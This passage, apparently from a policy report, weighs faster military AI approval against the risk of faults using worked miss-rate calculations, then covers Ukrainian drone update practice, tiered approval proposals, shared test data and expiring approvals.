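*g* · *n* · *T*(*T* + 1)/2

extra misses. Tripling the wait multiplies them by almost eight, because the old version keeps getting worse. The eight additional weeks cost 68 missed tanks.

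Now suppose the shorter approval carries a 10 percent chance of letting through a fault that the longer one would have caught. The fault makes the new version miss another 20 percent of tanks, and nobody notices for eight weeks. That would be 0.20 × 100 × 8 = 160 misses, or an average of 16 after allowing for the 10 percent chance. The shorter approval is clearly better on these numbers, but changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

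| Assumption changed | Misses avoided by approving at 4 weeks | Average misses from a fault | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 16 | 4 weeks |
| The old version's miss rate rises by only 0.2 points a week | 14 | 16 | 12 weeks, just |
| The chance of a fault getting through is 50 percent | 68 | 80 | 12 weeks |
| Nobody notices the fault for 40 weeks | 68 | 80 | 12 weeks |
| In week 5 the enemy replaces the cages with something neither version recognises | 0 | 16 | 12 weeks |

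The number of tanks does not affect the choice, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. The most important unknown is how many faults the extra eight weeks would catch. If those weeks are spent waiting for a signature, they would catch none, so removing the delay would not let more faults through. If they include the only night tests, they could catch many. The Pentagon could estimate the number by recording which faults testers find at each stage of approval and how late.

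The table also counts every error as a missed tank. If the fault instead made Wren mark five buses a week as military vehicles, a 10 percent chance of the fault would mean an average of four wrongly marked buses over eight weeks. The shorter approval would then be better only if wrongly marking one bus is less serious than missing 17 tanks. That may be true for Wren, because an analyst checks each mark. It would be very hard to defend for Plover, the fictional drone that attacks without a person's permission, because every such error could destroy a bus.

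### How Ukraine updates its drones

Ukrainian developers work under the pressure that the Pentagon's strategy describes. Drawing on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, Kostiuk and colleagues report that engineers, soldiers and repair crews exchange feedback directly. Most of the AI on Ukrainian drones is narrow. A small computer with a camera takes over for the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's radio link. Manufacturers tune each of these modules to one type of airframe, and crews cannot swap them in the field. This limits improvisation but also prevents untested combinations of module and airframe.

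No public figure appears to exist for how often developers retrain the models. United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* reports that crews can install software updates for one guidance module, the TFL-1, in minutes. Installation time does not show how long the developers tested the update.

The manufacturer usually tests first, and combat crews then find the remaining problems. In 2025 a reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched staff of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1, try out different attacks by flying a drone at an old Lada covered in protective nets on a road near Kyiv.

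DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes one such crew using the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, near Pokrovsk in March. The crew had trouble connecting to the ground station, and then the motor failed to start at the first launch. The drone took off at the second attempt, but cloud had moved in despite a good forecast. The pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew gave up. On a later flight in better weather, they hit a truck. The HX-2 can pick out targets for the pilot to confirm, but the crew's commander said the drone could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed.

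The crew kept using the drone. They had a support chat with the manufacturer, whose staff were due to visit. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also performed badly until the company acted on feedback, after which it hit more than half its targets in the area. This suggests that soldiers will tolerate a good deal of failure if someone explains and fixes it, which complicates Kane and Chaudhry's warning about trust.

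Other reports describe worse problems with the HX-2. According to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, seen by Bloomberg and described in the Kyiv Post, only 25 percent of the drones launched in frontline tests by one Ukrainian regiment, and Helsing's drones lacked components for their promised AI functions. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, the company calls the document unverified and says the HX-2 passed its tests and won approval for frontline use. The crew near Pokrovsk did have working target recognition a few months later. But if the presentation was accurate, the earlier drones did not match their specification, and a configuration audit on delivery would have shown this.

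Results also vary between units and systems. Major Maksym Gromov said his unit had launched 608 autonomous Lupynis drones in five months and hit 436 targets, or 72 percent, according to Resilience Media. He was speaking at an event that The Fourth Law helped to organise, and the figure does not show what the other 172 drones struck. But a Ukrainian specialist quoted by Euromaidan Press said that AI targeting "often failed to handle edge cases" and that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable worked far better.

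Frequent updates suit these drones because mistakes are cheap and easy to see. One drone equipped with the TFL-1 costs $448, a pilot normally chooses or confirms the target, and video often shows a miss within minutes. When a language model leaves a report out of an intelligence summary, nothing comparable reveals the omission. Even in Ukraine, frontline soldiers remain cautious about software that coordinates several drones at once, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that units typically fly only three to eight together.

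### Faster approval where less can go wrong

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney proposes matching the length of the approval process to the risk. A chatbot for office work would go through 72 hours of automated checks. A tool that helps with intelligence analysis or maintenance would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified it. Weapons and targeting systems would still need a full assurance case, however long that took.

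This grouping fits the calculation well, since the harm from an undetected fault varies far more between systems than the harm from a week's delay. But one language model can belong in all three groups. Heron, the fictional model that summarises shipping reports, could pass the 72-hour checks for drafting letters and be helping to choose targets a month later, unless each new use needs its own approval.

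Courtney's plan would also save time without dropping any tests. One service's certificate has no formal standing with another, so a model that the Air Force approved for monitoring aircraft engines must be certified from scratch when the Navy wants it for ship turbines. Under the plan, the Navy would examine the Air Force's evidence and test what differs at sea. Courtney expects the services to resist, and suggests that they get their authority back if a joint board misses its own deadlines in its first 18 months.

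The scheme is only a proposal. Britain already has more senior officials decide on riskier AI projects, but that does not determine how quickly testers can finish.

### Test data and ranges kept ready

Collecting and labelling data can take longer than running the tests, so preparing it in advance saves time without making the tests easier. Ukraine has done this with its Brave1 Dataroom, which gives developers images of targets taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, according to the Odessa Journal. A developer could use these images to check each part of an operating envelope separately. A defence ministry official says in United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform and cannot copy the data.

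More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that the quality of battlefield data varies widely, and one called cleaning and labelling it among the most expensive parts of the work. A shared training platform also does not replace a test set that developers never see.

The United States has made less progress. In the 2026 defence act, Congress authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models and a body to oversee them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the deadlines for all three had passed by August, and the Pentagon had not set up any of them. Memorandum 11 has since called for plans for an AI test range. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories. These would compare each new version with human analysts on classified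 data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* also identifies the lack of evaluation as the core problem in rapid adoption.

### Approvals that expire

Before software can run on a military network, officials have to accept that it will not endanger the network's security. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer, and Kane and Chaudhry say it can take twelve to eighteen. By then a supplier may have replaced the model. Kane and Chaudhry suggest granting provisional security approval quickly and monitoring the software afterwards. However fast the security check becomes, they insist that an independent evaluation of the model's accuracy should remain compulsory.

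The Pentagon has begun to try the security part of this. Its Software Fast Track initiative favours continuous monitoring over a single inspection, and Congress has written continuous authorisation into law. The effect so far seems small. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, none of the Pentagon decision-makers reported a wait of less than six months.

An expiry date could also apply to the model's performance, though the Pentagon seems not to have tried this. After four weeks of tests, officials might approve the new Wren for only eight weeks, and only for three units whose analysts check every mark. The approval would lapse unless testers finished the remaining work by then. In the calculation above, this would stop a fault from going unnoticed for 40 weeks and reduce the average harm from 80 missed tanks to 16, or fewer with only three units exposed.

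Reviewing such approvals takes staff. If a quarter of the 173 programmes on the test office's list contained a model that changed every month, the office would face about 520 decisions a year. That is 18 or 19 for each of the 28 posts in its weapons areas, on top of their existing work. A commander in the middle of an operation will also press for an extension when the date arrives. Officials will find it very hard to refuse unless they have settled in advance which version the unit will use instead.
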